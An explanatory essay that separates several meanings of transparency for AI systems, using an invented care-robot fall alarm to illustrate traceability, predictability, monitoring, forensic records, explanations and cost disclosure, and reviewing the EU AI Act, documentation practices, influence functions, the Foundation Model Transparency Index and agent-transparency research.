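# What "transparency" means when it is asked of AI systems

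## Why one word came to cover several demands

Transparency requires that someone be able to find out or understand something about an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Legislators use the word in statutes, engineers in technical standards and companies in their published principles, but they do not all want the same thing. A company that publishes its source code, a hospital that logs what a machine did overnight and a bank that tells a customer why its software turned down her loan can all claim to have been transparent, though each has done something different.

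### One fall and six questions

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. A care robot is a machine that performs tasks in a place where people receive care. Existing ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, are mostly assistive machines that help with jobs such as lifting patients or moving supplies. The robot in this example monitors a patient's room for falls. Its sensors supply three readings, each from 0 to 1: the force of an impact, the stillness that follows it, and a cry for help. The software then computes

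score = 0.5 × impact + 0.3 × stillness + 0.2 × cry for help

and calls a nurse if the score is 0.70 or more. One night the patient falls and makes no sound. The readings are 0.8, 0.9 and 0, which gives 0.40 + 0.27 + 0 = 0.67, and the robot does not call a nurse. Until version 2.3 of the software the threshold had been 0.65, and the same fall would have brought one. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the robot, raised the threshold because false alarms cost it money. The patient believed that any fall would bring a nurse.

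*Design traceability* is the ability to follow a system's behaviour back to the data, requirements and decisions that produced it. For example, someone could use the operator's history of changes to find out where the figure 0.70 came from.

The patient complains instead that the robot did something unexpected. *Interactive transparency* is a user's ability to anticipate what the system will do next or would do in a given case. A complete change history in the operator's files would not have given the patient that ability.

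Another question is whether anybody could have noticed at the time. The score briefly stood at 0.67, just short of the threshold, and a nurse or a second program that could see it might have raised the alarm anyway. *Runtime monitoring*, which engineers also call online state-space monitoring, means observing a system's internal state while it runs and comparing it with the permitted or expected state. By the next morning it was too late for an alarm, and what mattered was whether the robot had kept its readings. *Forensic transparency* is the ability to reconstruct, from records made at the time, what a system did and what state it was in.

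Suppose the records exist and the family asks why no nurse came. *Explainability* is the ability to give a person an understandable account of why the system produced a particular output. Here, the explanation is that the impact was hard and the patient lay still, but silence added nothing to the score, and the total fell 0.03 short. A cry reading of only 0.15 would have made up the difference. This explanation is correct, but it omits that the operator saved money on false alarms while the patient unknowingly bore the extra risk. That omission concerns *cost transparency*, the absence of hidden prices, data collection, commercial interests or other burdens in using the system, which is close to the British robotics principle against deceptive design.

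The six questions require different materials to answer, so an operator could answer one without answering the others. For example, it could post the formula on the ward wall but keep no records of its use, or it could keep perfect records and not let anyone see them.

### Three causes of opacity

A system is opaque to a person when that person cannot find out or understand something about it, whatever the cause. The definition refers to a person because the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another. For example, the rise from 0.65 to 0.70 was obvious to the operator but opaque to the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes a system as opaque *to* the affected person who cannot know how it reached its output.

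*How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. In the first, a company or state keeps the workings secret. In the second, the workings are open to inspection, but the person inspecting them lacks the technical skill to understand them. The third comes from the scale and complexity of machine-learning models, which can prevent even someone with access and technical skill from understanding them.

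The remedy depends on the kind of opacity. If the operator treats its threshold as a trade secret, publishing it removes the obstacle. Publishing it helps much less when a patient has never come across a weighted sum and needs somebody to explain in ordinary words that a silent fall may not count. The care robot does not have the third kind of opacity, because its rule consists of three multiplications, an addition and a comparison.

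It would arise if the rule came from machine learning. Someone who writes a program by hand chooses each step and can usually say why it is there. With a learned model, the developer chooses examples and a training procedure, which adjusts numerical parameters, often a very large number of them, until the outputs fit the examples. A rival manufacturer might train a neural network, a common type of learned model, on thousands of recordings of falls and of harmless bumps. An engineer would not find a 0.5 that stands for impact anywhere in the resulting file. The influence of a hard landing would be spread over many parameters, whose final values would depend in part on the order in which the examples arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used, and that in systems that go on learning, those patterns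 change as new data come in.

The example of the care robot suggests that this third cause, though the most specific to AI, does not explain the whole problem of transparency. Anyone can work the robot's arithmetic on paper, yet the formula does not contain the reason for the threshold, that night's readings, the patient's expectations or the operator's savings.

### How the word spread

The term was already broad before it was applied to AI. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, searched the Web of Science, a large index of scientific journals, and found that the word was rare before 1970 but that its use grew steeply from 1990, reaching almost 7,000 publications a year by 2018. These figures don't measure the political sense alone, because the heaviest users are physicists, materials scientists and specialists in optics, who mean that light passes through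 something. But the political sense was also spreading in those years. Campaigners and international bodies adopted it in their work against corruption in the 1990s, and financial crises and company scandals then brought it into debates about corporate governance.

Larsson and Heintz also point to a metaphor that people use without noticing, in which knowing something is seeing it. We speak of a clear argument and of being kept in the dark. Transparency therefore sounds good, and a "black box" sounds bad, before anyone has specified what there is to see. The metaphor also doesn't specify who is looking. That probably explains much of the word's spread, since people can use it for almost any demand for knowledge about a machine.

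Official definitions had already diverged by the time governments turned to AI. The glossary in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) lists several. The engineering association IEEE extended the term to cover traceability, explicability and interpretability. The intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) observed that for technologists, transparency mostly concerns the process of developing, training and deploying a system. Another OECD entry describes "optimisation transparency", which covers a system's goals and results and so need not involve its inner workings.

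The best-known measure of how common the demand had become dates from the same period. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, more than any other principle. The researchers grouped eight terms under that heading, including explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". This grouping cannot fully explain why transparency came first, because justice and fairness covered about twice as many terms and still came second, with 68 documents. The sample is also lopsided, with more than a third of the documents coming from the United States and the United Kingdom and no African or South American country appearing in its own right.

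The guidelines agreed on the word "transparency" but differed widely on what it meant. Jobin and colleagues found that some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose the use of data, the system's limitations, the evidence for using AI at all, who was responsible for it, or how much money was invested in it. Most documents presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve the technology, while others valued it for legal purposes, for winning trust or, in a few cases, for democratic participation. To achieve it, data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while private companies tended to propose technical solutions.

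A smaller exercise shows the same mixture at close range. Taylor, Pickering and colleagues (2018), in *Responsible AI*, reported a consultation by the Delphi method, in which experts respond to a question, see a digest of one another's responses and then respond again. The organisers invited 88 people. Twelve took part in the first round, ten in the second and eight in the third, and a statement passed if one side had more than twice the votes of the other. Four statements about transparency passed:

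- AI decisions need to be transparent, explained and justified (nine votes to one).
- Lay people, and not only technical experts, need to understand them (eight to two).
- Transparency has to cover the provenance of data as well as the decisions (eight to two).
- It requires a track record of reliability and comprehensible past behaviour (eight to two).

The list touches on several of the six senses but does not match them. The first two statements concern explainability. Based on the third, the report recommends recording where data and decisions came from as an audit trail, which would serve both design traceability and forensic transparency. Comprehensible past behaviour helps a user anticipate future behaviour. Panellists supported monitoring by nine votes to one, but the organisers had filed it under regulation and control. None of the four statements mentions costs or commercial interests.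 With ten voters, the margins mean little. The comments are more useful. One panellist who rejected the fourth statement wrote, "There are many ways to be transparent." The same person thought that reliability and comprehensibility mattered for trust, which is a separate matter.

Later frameworks still used "transparency" for several demands. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) uses it to cover disclosure of design purposes and data sources, user interfaces that show how a system makes decisions, and logging systems in autonomous vehicles. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) calls for a system's design, operation and decisions to be understandable, explainable and traceable for both technical and non-technical people. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) tabulates seven definitions from different perspectives and describes the word as "too overloaded with distinct meanings"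 to state a policy aim on its own.

### What, to whom, when and for what purpose

An overloaded word can still be useful if the person who uses it supplies the missing details. Four of them do most of the work: what is to be transparent, to whom, when, and for what purpose. Larsson and Heintz treat the second as a key question. The people with an answer to it are the system's stakeholders, which here means anyone with a reason to know about the system: user, affected person, developer, regulator, investigator or the public. (The roboticist Alan Winfield's groups of stakeholders divide them more finely.)

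For the care robot, the details typically come out as follows.

| Sense | What | To whom | When | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design traceability | The origin of the 0.70 threshold | Developer, regulator | Any time after the decision | To learn who chose it and on what grounds |
| Interactive transparency | What the robot does after a silent fall | Patient | Before and during use | To rely on the robot only as far as it deserves |
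| Runtime monitoring | The score of 0.67 | Nurse or engineer on duty | At the moment of the fall | To step in |
| Forensic transparency | The readings, score and software version | Investigator | Afterwards | To establish what happened |
| Explainability | The reasons for not calling a nurse | Patient, family | After the output | To understand or dispute it |
| Cost transparency | The operator's saving on false alarms | Patient, public | Before agreeing to use the robot | To choose with the price in view |

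A change in one column can change what counts as success. An engineer who asks why the robot made no call may want the three weights and the three readings, but those six numbers might not help the patient understand. The purpose can also be a reason to disclose less. Larsson and Heintz note that too much openness in the wrong setting lets people game a system, as may happen with a fraud detector whose rules are public. That objection has little force here because few patients would want to game a fall alarm.

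### The AI Act's separate duties

Legislators who want to enforce a demand have to specify these details, and the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does so in several articles. Article 11 covers technical documentation, Article 12 record-keeping, Article 13 transparency towards the organisations that deploy a system, and Article 86 a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Article 50 adds further transparency duties, for instance for systems that interact directly with people or generate synthetic content. Only Articles 13 and 50 have "transparency" in their titles.

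The duties also start at different times. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the timetable in July 2026. Articles 11 to 13 cover high-risk systems, which the Act defines partly by use (Annex III) and partly by reference to existing product law (Annex I). Under the amended *Article 113*, these articles apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

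Article 50's duties were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT stressed when the Omnibus came into force. The exception, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, is that providers whose systems were on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty in Article 50(2) to mark synthetic content.

The date that would apply to the care robot depends on how the law classifies it. If it counts as machinery, it follows the separate route described in the guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. Under the Omnibus, machinery is no longer in the full high-risk regime, and the European Commission must write the equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation. These are intended to apply from 2 August 2028.

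## Tracing a system's behaviour to its design

The AI Act'sduty on technical documentation, in Article 11, comes closest of its separate duties to design traceability, the first of the six senses. The idea did not start with AI. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which one can link separate items in a project, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. Azarang also cites a more demanding engineering definition, in which each element of a product establishes "its reason for existing". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends tracing to people, linking an outcome to the parties responsible as well as to design choices and the use of data.

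Publishing source code does not achieve this. The care robot's code contains the figure 0.70, but unless a programmer left a comment, it does not show that the figure was once 0.65, who changed it or why. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* notes that source code may offer little value even to people who only want a general understanding of an algorithm, although a court investigating an accident would probably want it. In a large system, the relevant facts are also scattered. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) draws on work by Singh, Cobbe and Norval on "decision provenance", which holds that accountability requires following data through connected components and between organisations, not just inspecting a model.

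A trace also differs from an explanation of an output. "The score was 0.67 and the threshold is 0.70" explains why no nurse came, but not why the threshold is 0.70. A trace starts from the threshold and works back to the design decisions behind it. A manufacturer could also have a complete file for tracing a neural network's design, with every recording and every engineer listed, and still be unable to tell a family why the network gave one particular fall a low score.

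### From requirement to deployment

The care robot's formula uses no training data, so a better example of the full chain is the rival manufacturer's neural network, which learned from recordings of falls and harmless bumps. Practice varies, but a well-documented chain would look roughly like this.

| From | To | What joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Design decision | Traceability matrix |
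| Design decision | Dataset and labels | Datasheet |
| Dataset and labels | Training run | Data lineage record |
| Training run | Model version | Version hash, stored with the run's settings |
| Model version | Test | Model card or test report that gives the hash |
| Test | Deployment | Release record with the same hash |

A traceability matrix is a table with a row for each requirement and columns for the parts of the design that meet it and the tests that check it. For a fall detector, one row might list the requirement to detect a fall when the patient makes no sound, the sensors that make this possible, and the number of a test with silent falls. An empty cell in the last column means nobody tested the requirement. Engineers also read the matrix from components to requirements, because a component that appears in no row has no documented reason for being there.

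A datasheet, a format proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes who made a dataset and why, what it contains, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. The rival's datasheet should give the number of silent falls among the recordings and the instructions to the labellers. If those instructions told labellers to mark a fall only when they heard a cry, the network would learn to ignore silent falls, and a reader could discover this from the datasheet.

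The datasheet describes a collection, whereas a data lineage record follows a particular copy of it through each filter and conversion into the training run. If a cleaning script discarded recordings with a weak audio signal, for example, the silent falls would disappear before training, but the datasheet would still list them. The web-standards body W3C has published a common format for lineage records, called PROV.

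The training run produces a file of parameters, which the manufacturer needs to be able to identify later. A version hash is a short string that a program computes from the file's contents, so changing even one parameter changes the string. A label such as "version 2.3" can stay the same even if someone replaces the file. Azarang calls the hash a content-addressed reference and the label a nominal one.

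Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes a model's intended use, its test results under various conditions and its limits. The card links those results to a model only if it identifies the model exactly. Otherwise a team can change the model and keep citing the old results. Azarang counts this as a break in the evidence because the evaluation did not cover the change.

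The last link, between what a team tested and what it deployed, is weak in practice. Azarang describes an automated delivery pipeline that approved a release although the field identifying the tested system was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and none of the pipeline's own checks detected this. To find out how common the problem is, Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software or serving models, grading every item twice, the second time blind. No platform had a default record with a hash covering everything that determines an AI system's behaviour: the model version, its instructions, its tools, its sources of retrieved information and its runtime settings. Of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents, 16 did record fixed version numbers for the combination of these components.

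This single-author preprint grades platforms on what their vendors' documentation describes, so a platform with an undocumented feature would count as lacking it. Azarang also limits the claim to systems whose parts can change independently of the source code. The care robot is probably not one of them. If its weights and threshold are in the source code, an ordinary hash of that code identifies its behaviour completely.

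### The history of the threshold

The trace is short for the care robot. An investigator starts with the event log, which shows the missing call and the night's score of 0.67, and then finds the threshold of 0.70 in the installed software. The change history shows that the threshold was 0.65 until version 2.3. According to the change record, the operator raised it to save the cost of false alarms. The investigator can then apply both thresholds to the same readings and see that the earlier software would have called a nurse, since 0.67 is above 0.65 but below 0.70.

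The trace also shows that the change affects more than this one fall. With a stillness reading of 0.9 and no cry, the old threshold required an impact of at least 0.76, and the new one requires 0.86. At that stillness reading, any silent fall with an impact between those values used to bring a nurse and no longer does. A row for silent falls in the traceability matrix would show whether anyone tested that range before the release, or whether the operator relied on tests of the earlier version.

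This does not prove that the change was wrong. Scores from 0.65 up to 0.70 presumably included many of the false alarms the operator wanted to eliminate, and nurses who answer fewer false alarms may reach real falls sooner. Judging the decision requires knowing how many real falls scored in that range and whether the operator had counted them. Even a complete trace can lead to a decision made without evidence. Azarang uses *justifiability* for whether the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit the change, and treats it as a separate question from traceability.

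Tracing can also stop too early. If the manufacturer wrote the formula and the operator changed the threshold, the reasons are in the files of two organisations. A regulator who asks only the manufacturer may find a careful justification of the original threshold, 0.65, but not the operator's reasons for changing it.

### Learned models and influence functions

The documents in the chain still exist for a learned model, but they establish less because no fixed rules determine its behaviour in advance (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). People at the rival manufacturer chose the recordings and the labels, but nobody chose the value of any given parameter. An engineer can trace a parameter to a training run and the run to a dataset, but every other parameter in the file has the same trace, so tracing cannot show what made the network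 underrate a silent fall.

Some decisions remain as traceable as before. The network may output a number between 0 and 1, but a person still has to decide how high that number must be before the robot calls a nurse. If the rival raised that cut-off, its change history would be as clear as the care robot's.

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with training-data attribution, which scores each training example by its contribution to a particular output. The score is meant to reflect what the model would have done if the developer had left that example out. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the results, then repeat this for every example. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that this procedure, called *leave-one-out retraining*, is infeasible for large language models.

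An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as estimating what happens to the parameters, and so to the predictions, if one training example counts very slightly more. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, or error, of a model with parameters θ on example z, and let θ* be the parameters after training, which the method assumes to minimise the average loss over n examples. Now add a small extra weight ε to example z. The best parameters shift by about

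−ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where the gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and the Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which describe how sharply it curves. The effect on another case z′, such as the fall under investigation, follows by multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on z′. Per unit of ε, that gives

influence(z, z′) = −∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

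Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in the loss on z′ is −influence(z, z′)/n. If the result is positive, the model would do worse on z′ without z. *CUPID* (2025) uses the same −1/n step to estimate how individual training samples affect a robot's performance.

A model with one parameter illustrates how close an influence function's estimate comes to the true effect of removing a training case. Suppose the model predicts how many minutes a patient lies still after a fall, always gives the same answer, and is trained by minimising squared error on five cases of 2, 6, 7, 7 and 8 minutes. Its answer is their average, 6. Without the 2-minute case, the average would be 7. The influence function predicts an increase of 4/5, to 6.8. With thousands of cases, the difference between the estimate and the true value would be negligible.

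The method works less well for neural networks, and *Under the Influence* lists several reasons. The loss often has flat or downward-curving directions, so H has no inverse or a misleading one, and developers rarely train a network all the way to a minimum. Leave-one-out retraining is an awkward target in any case, because its results are highly sensitive to chance variation between training runs and it tends to miss the effect of groups of examples. If a dataset contains forty near-identical recordings of a bump, removing any one of them changes the network very little, though the forty together may have affected it a great deal.

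Checking the estimates takes a lot of computation even for small models. *LoRIF* (2026) compared attribution scores with the results of actual retraining on GPT2-small, a tiny language model by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one chosen example. Measuring the effect of 50 examples therefore took 2,550 training runs.

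For larger models, researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as whether a method can find the training documents that contain a fact the model has stated. The results conflict. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results by matching words, beat gradient-based methods on some benchmarks, including one from 2025, and lost to them on another from 2026. BM25 uses no information from the model, so its success on some benchmarks makes it hard to treat an attribution score as a finding about what caused an output. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* is more favourable, calling influence functions practical and theoretically grounded. That may be fair for debugging, because an engineer can inspect the ten highest-scoring recordings and lose little if half of them are irrelevant. An investigator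 assigning responsibility needs more than that. Even a perfect score would identify only the recording, and the investigator would still need the datasheet and the lineage record to learn who included it and why.

### Traceability in European guidelines and law

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines in 2019 that divide transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a page from a European research project, restates the guidelines. For traceability, it says developers should document the datasets, how the data were gathered and labelled, the algorithms, and the system's decisions to the best possible standard. These records are meant to help find out why a decision was wrong and prevent the same mistake.

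This is broader than design traceability because it also covers the system's own decisions, which are documented by keeping event logs. It is narrower in that the guidelines put the reasons for design choices and for deploying a system under explainability. For the care robot, the rise from 0.65 to 0.70 would therefore come under traceability, and the reason for it under explainability.

The AI Act makes parts of this binding. Article 11 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum content, which covers most of the chain:

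- the intended purpose, and the version with its relation to earlier versions
- the general logic and the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions
- the origin, selection and labelling of the training data
- the test procedures, with dated and signed reports
- the changes that the provider makes during the system's life.

If these rules applied to the care robot, the documentation would have to include the reasons for a threshold of 0.65. But that duty falls on the provider, and the operator changed the figure. Under Article 25, an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, but it is unclear whether moving a threshold by 0.05 would count as a substantial modification.

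Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation for the authorities. Under Annex XI, this includes the model's architecture, its main design choices, the source of its training data and the computing power used. Providers must give a shorter set of information, listed in Annex XII, to companies that build products on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

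Only the last of these documents is necessarily public. A regulator may therefore be able to trace a system's behaviour to its design when patients, journalists and researchers, who depend on what companies choose to disclose, cannot.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures that choice. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third and latest edition, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use.

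The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources, with an AI agent searching in parallel. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Company | Model | Score out of 100 |
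|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 |

(Wan and colleagues also give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only the figures above give the average they report, 40.69.) The scores describe the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, which are now an older generation.

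The average had been 58 in 2024. Changes to the index account for some of the drop, because the researchers replaced 55 indicators, left only nine unchanged, made several stricter and added new companies. But some companies also withdrew information. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. The share of contacted companies willing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

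Disclosure is uneven along the chain from requirement to deployment, so outsiders can often learn that a model has changed but seldom what went into it. All 13 companies publish a change log, which belongs near the end of the chain. Near the beginning, companies satisfied on average 31% of the indicators on acquiring data and 15% of those on the data's properties, and eight companies satisfied none of the indicators on properties. Model cards do not make up for this, as Wan and colleagues found that many companies' model cards or technical reports omit basic facts such as the model's size and architecture.

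EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, objected that the index's first edition measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. The group argued that without the model's parameters and training data, readers have to take many claims in a company's report on trust, yet access to both was worth only 3 points out of 100. The critics had an interest in the matter because they had ties to BLOOM-Z, a model they thought the index had underrated. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), whose own scoring tool uses only public documents, likewise notes that the 2024 edition relied on what developers reported about themselves.

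The objection about accuracy is sound. An indicator typically records whether a company has disclosed something, and the scoring procedure doesn't include checking the statement against the company's data or machines. The care robot's operator could earn the point for a change log even if the log left out the new threshold. In 2025 a developer could earn some points by stating that it lacked the information and naming who had it.

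Design traceability consists largely of documents, so the broader complaint that documentation is not really transparency is less convincing here. The documents' value depends on whether someone outside the company can test them. The 2025 edition moved toward outside testing by counting an evaluation as reproducible only if its code and prompts are published. Two of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, met that standard for tests of their models' capabilities, and only IBM met it for tests of risks.

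## Whether a user can anticipate what the system will do

The documents that make a design traceable rarely reach the person a robot cares for, who mainly needs to know what the robot will do after a fall. Interactive transparency is a user's ability to predict correctly what the system will do. Anyone can test for it by describing new cases to users, asking what the system will do in each, and comparing their answers with what it does.

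Machine-learning researchers call a model *simulatable* if people can anticipate what it will do, because the user in effect runs the model in their head. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that users' behaviour should determine whether a model is interpretable, whatever its designers think. They think nobody can measure interpretability directly, so researchers can only vary things like the number of inputs and measure what people manage to do.

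### Scoring the patient's predictions

Here is how the patient's belief that any fall would bring a nurse performs on five falls, one of them the fall that happened.

| Fall | Impact | Stillness | Cry | Score | Does the robot call? | Patient's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a shout | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| Hard, silent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| The actual fall | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 | No | Yes |
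| Slide from the bed, with a shout | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.63 | No | Yes |
| Very hard, but the patient moves at once | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.56 | No | Yes |

The patient is right about two of the five. Under the old threshold of 0.65, three of the same answers would have been correct. Version 2.3 therefore made the robot less transparent to the patient in this sense, although the patient's belief had not changed.

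The result depends heavily on which cases are tested. If nine in ten of the test falls had been hard and loud, the patient would have scored at least 90% without knowing that silence matters. A useful test therefore includes cases where a plausible false belief and the true rule lead to different predictions. It also compares each user's score with the score from giving the same answer every time, as this patient does.

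Knowing the mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score. A nurse who has worked with the robot for months might predict it well without having seen the formula. A patient who has memorised the formula still can't tell after a fall whether the impact was 0.80 or 0.86.

### Predictable and legible motion

People watching a robot move make inferences in two directions, from the goal to the movement and from the movement to the goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call motion *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement. Roboticists had often assumed that predictable motion is also legible. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion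 planning*, compare predictable motion to writing a diary in one's usual hand, with little effort, and legible motion to writing more carefully for someone else to read.

Both definitions start from a cost function C, which represents what the observer expects the robot to economise on, such as the length of its path. The predictability of a trajectory ξ is

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

so the cheapest path is the most predictable one. Legibility depends on the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal G* after watching the movement up to time t:

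legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to the early part of the movement. It could be T − t, for example, where T is the total duration. To obtain the probability, Dragan and Srinivasa apply Bayes' rule. Let S be the starting point, Q the hand's current position and V_G(x) the cost of the cheapest path from a point x to a goal G. Then

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(−C[path from S to Q] − V_G(Q) + V_G(S)) × P(G)

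A goal is likely, in other words, if the route so far, finished as cheaply as possible, costs little more than going there directly.

Suppose a robot hand at (0, 0) has to pick up a green cup at (5, 12), while a red cup stands at (−5, 12). Shorter paths score higher, and the observer initially considers the two cups equally likely targets. Each cup is 13 units away. If the hand goes straight for the green cup, after 2 units it is 11 units from that cup and 11.68 from the red one, and the observer gives green a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.68), or 66%. If the hand first moves 2 units to the right, the distances are 12.37 and 13.89, and the probability is 82%. But this path is 14.37 units long, so its predictability score is about a quarter of the direct path's. The detour reveals the goal sooner, but an observer who already knew the goal would find it odd.

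The conflict arises from ambiguity. With only one cup on the table, the direct path would serve both purposes.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants rated how well a movement matched the one they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On average, the direct path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and the exaggerated path scored higher for quick and correct guesses, 6.75 against 5.73. Both effects were small. The paper also reports that the direct path was more expected for the human arm, but it gives p = 0.28, so either the figure is a misprint or the result does not support the claim.

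People did not expect HERB's direct reach any more than its detour. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, they got five different answers. One person expected it to move a single joint at a time, and another expected it to push against the other object for support. This is a serious problem for the formulas, because C is supposed to describe what the observer expects, and these observers had no shared expectation. Exaggerating the motion also helps only up to a point. In a further test with 90 people, a very large detour made viewers less confident about the goal and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

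The care robot's problem is similar even though it hardly needs to move. If it gives no sign after a fall, the patient can't tell whether it has called a nurse. If it said "I have not called a nurse", the patient would know immediately and could shout, which would raise the score above 0.70.

### Information for the operator of an agent

A person who supervises several machines from a distance has to rely on a screen. The US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what that screen should show. It defines agent transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Its model adapts Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what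 will happen next.

Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. On a ward, the screen might show that the robot is monitoring the room and does not plan to call. Level 2 adds the reasoning and the constraints behind it. For the robot, these are a hard impact, a long stillness, no cry, and a total of 0.67 against a threshold of 0.70. Level 3 adds the agent's predictions, its likelihood of success and its uncertainty. The care robot could not supply this, because its formula does not estimate the chance that a patient is lying hurt. Endsley's levels build on one another, but an operator may not need all of Chen and colleagues' levels. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result.

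Chen and colleagues think transparency should improve the match between trust and reliability, so that operators accept the agent's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They do not expect trust itself to rise, since an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. The patient's mistake was to trust the robot with a kind of fall that it handled badly.

The evidence that such displays work is mixed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the five studies available at the time. Participants typically directed simulated vehicles or soldiers with help from an agent, and the researchers varied how much the agent revealed. In one study, by Mercado and colleagues, participants had to accept or reject a recommended plan. Showing the agent's reasons raised the rate of correct acceptances by 11%,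 to 87%. Showing its uncertainty as well raised the rate to 89%, but this further increase was not reliable.

Two of the five studies found that performance fell when the display showed more than the agent's reasons. In one of them, the display added only the age of the report behind each recommendation, and operators seemed unsure how to interpret it. There was no clear effect on workload or response time. Findings on trust differed. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the display included information about uncertainty, while Selkowitz and colleagues found that it rose when the display included the agent's reasoning and that adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further.

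The developers of the model are more positive. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent, and that operators saw transparent agents as more trustworthy. A later review, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), calls the model effective for shared understanding and for calibrating trust. Bhaskara's reading seems closer to the detailed results, in which giving reasons usually helped but the fullest display was often not the best. Chen also co-authored at least three of the five studies. By the model's own standard, higher ratings for trustworthiness are an improvement only if the agents were in fact trustworthy.

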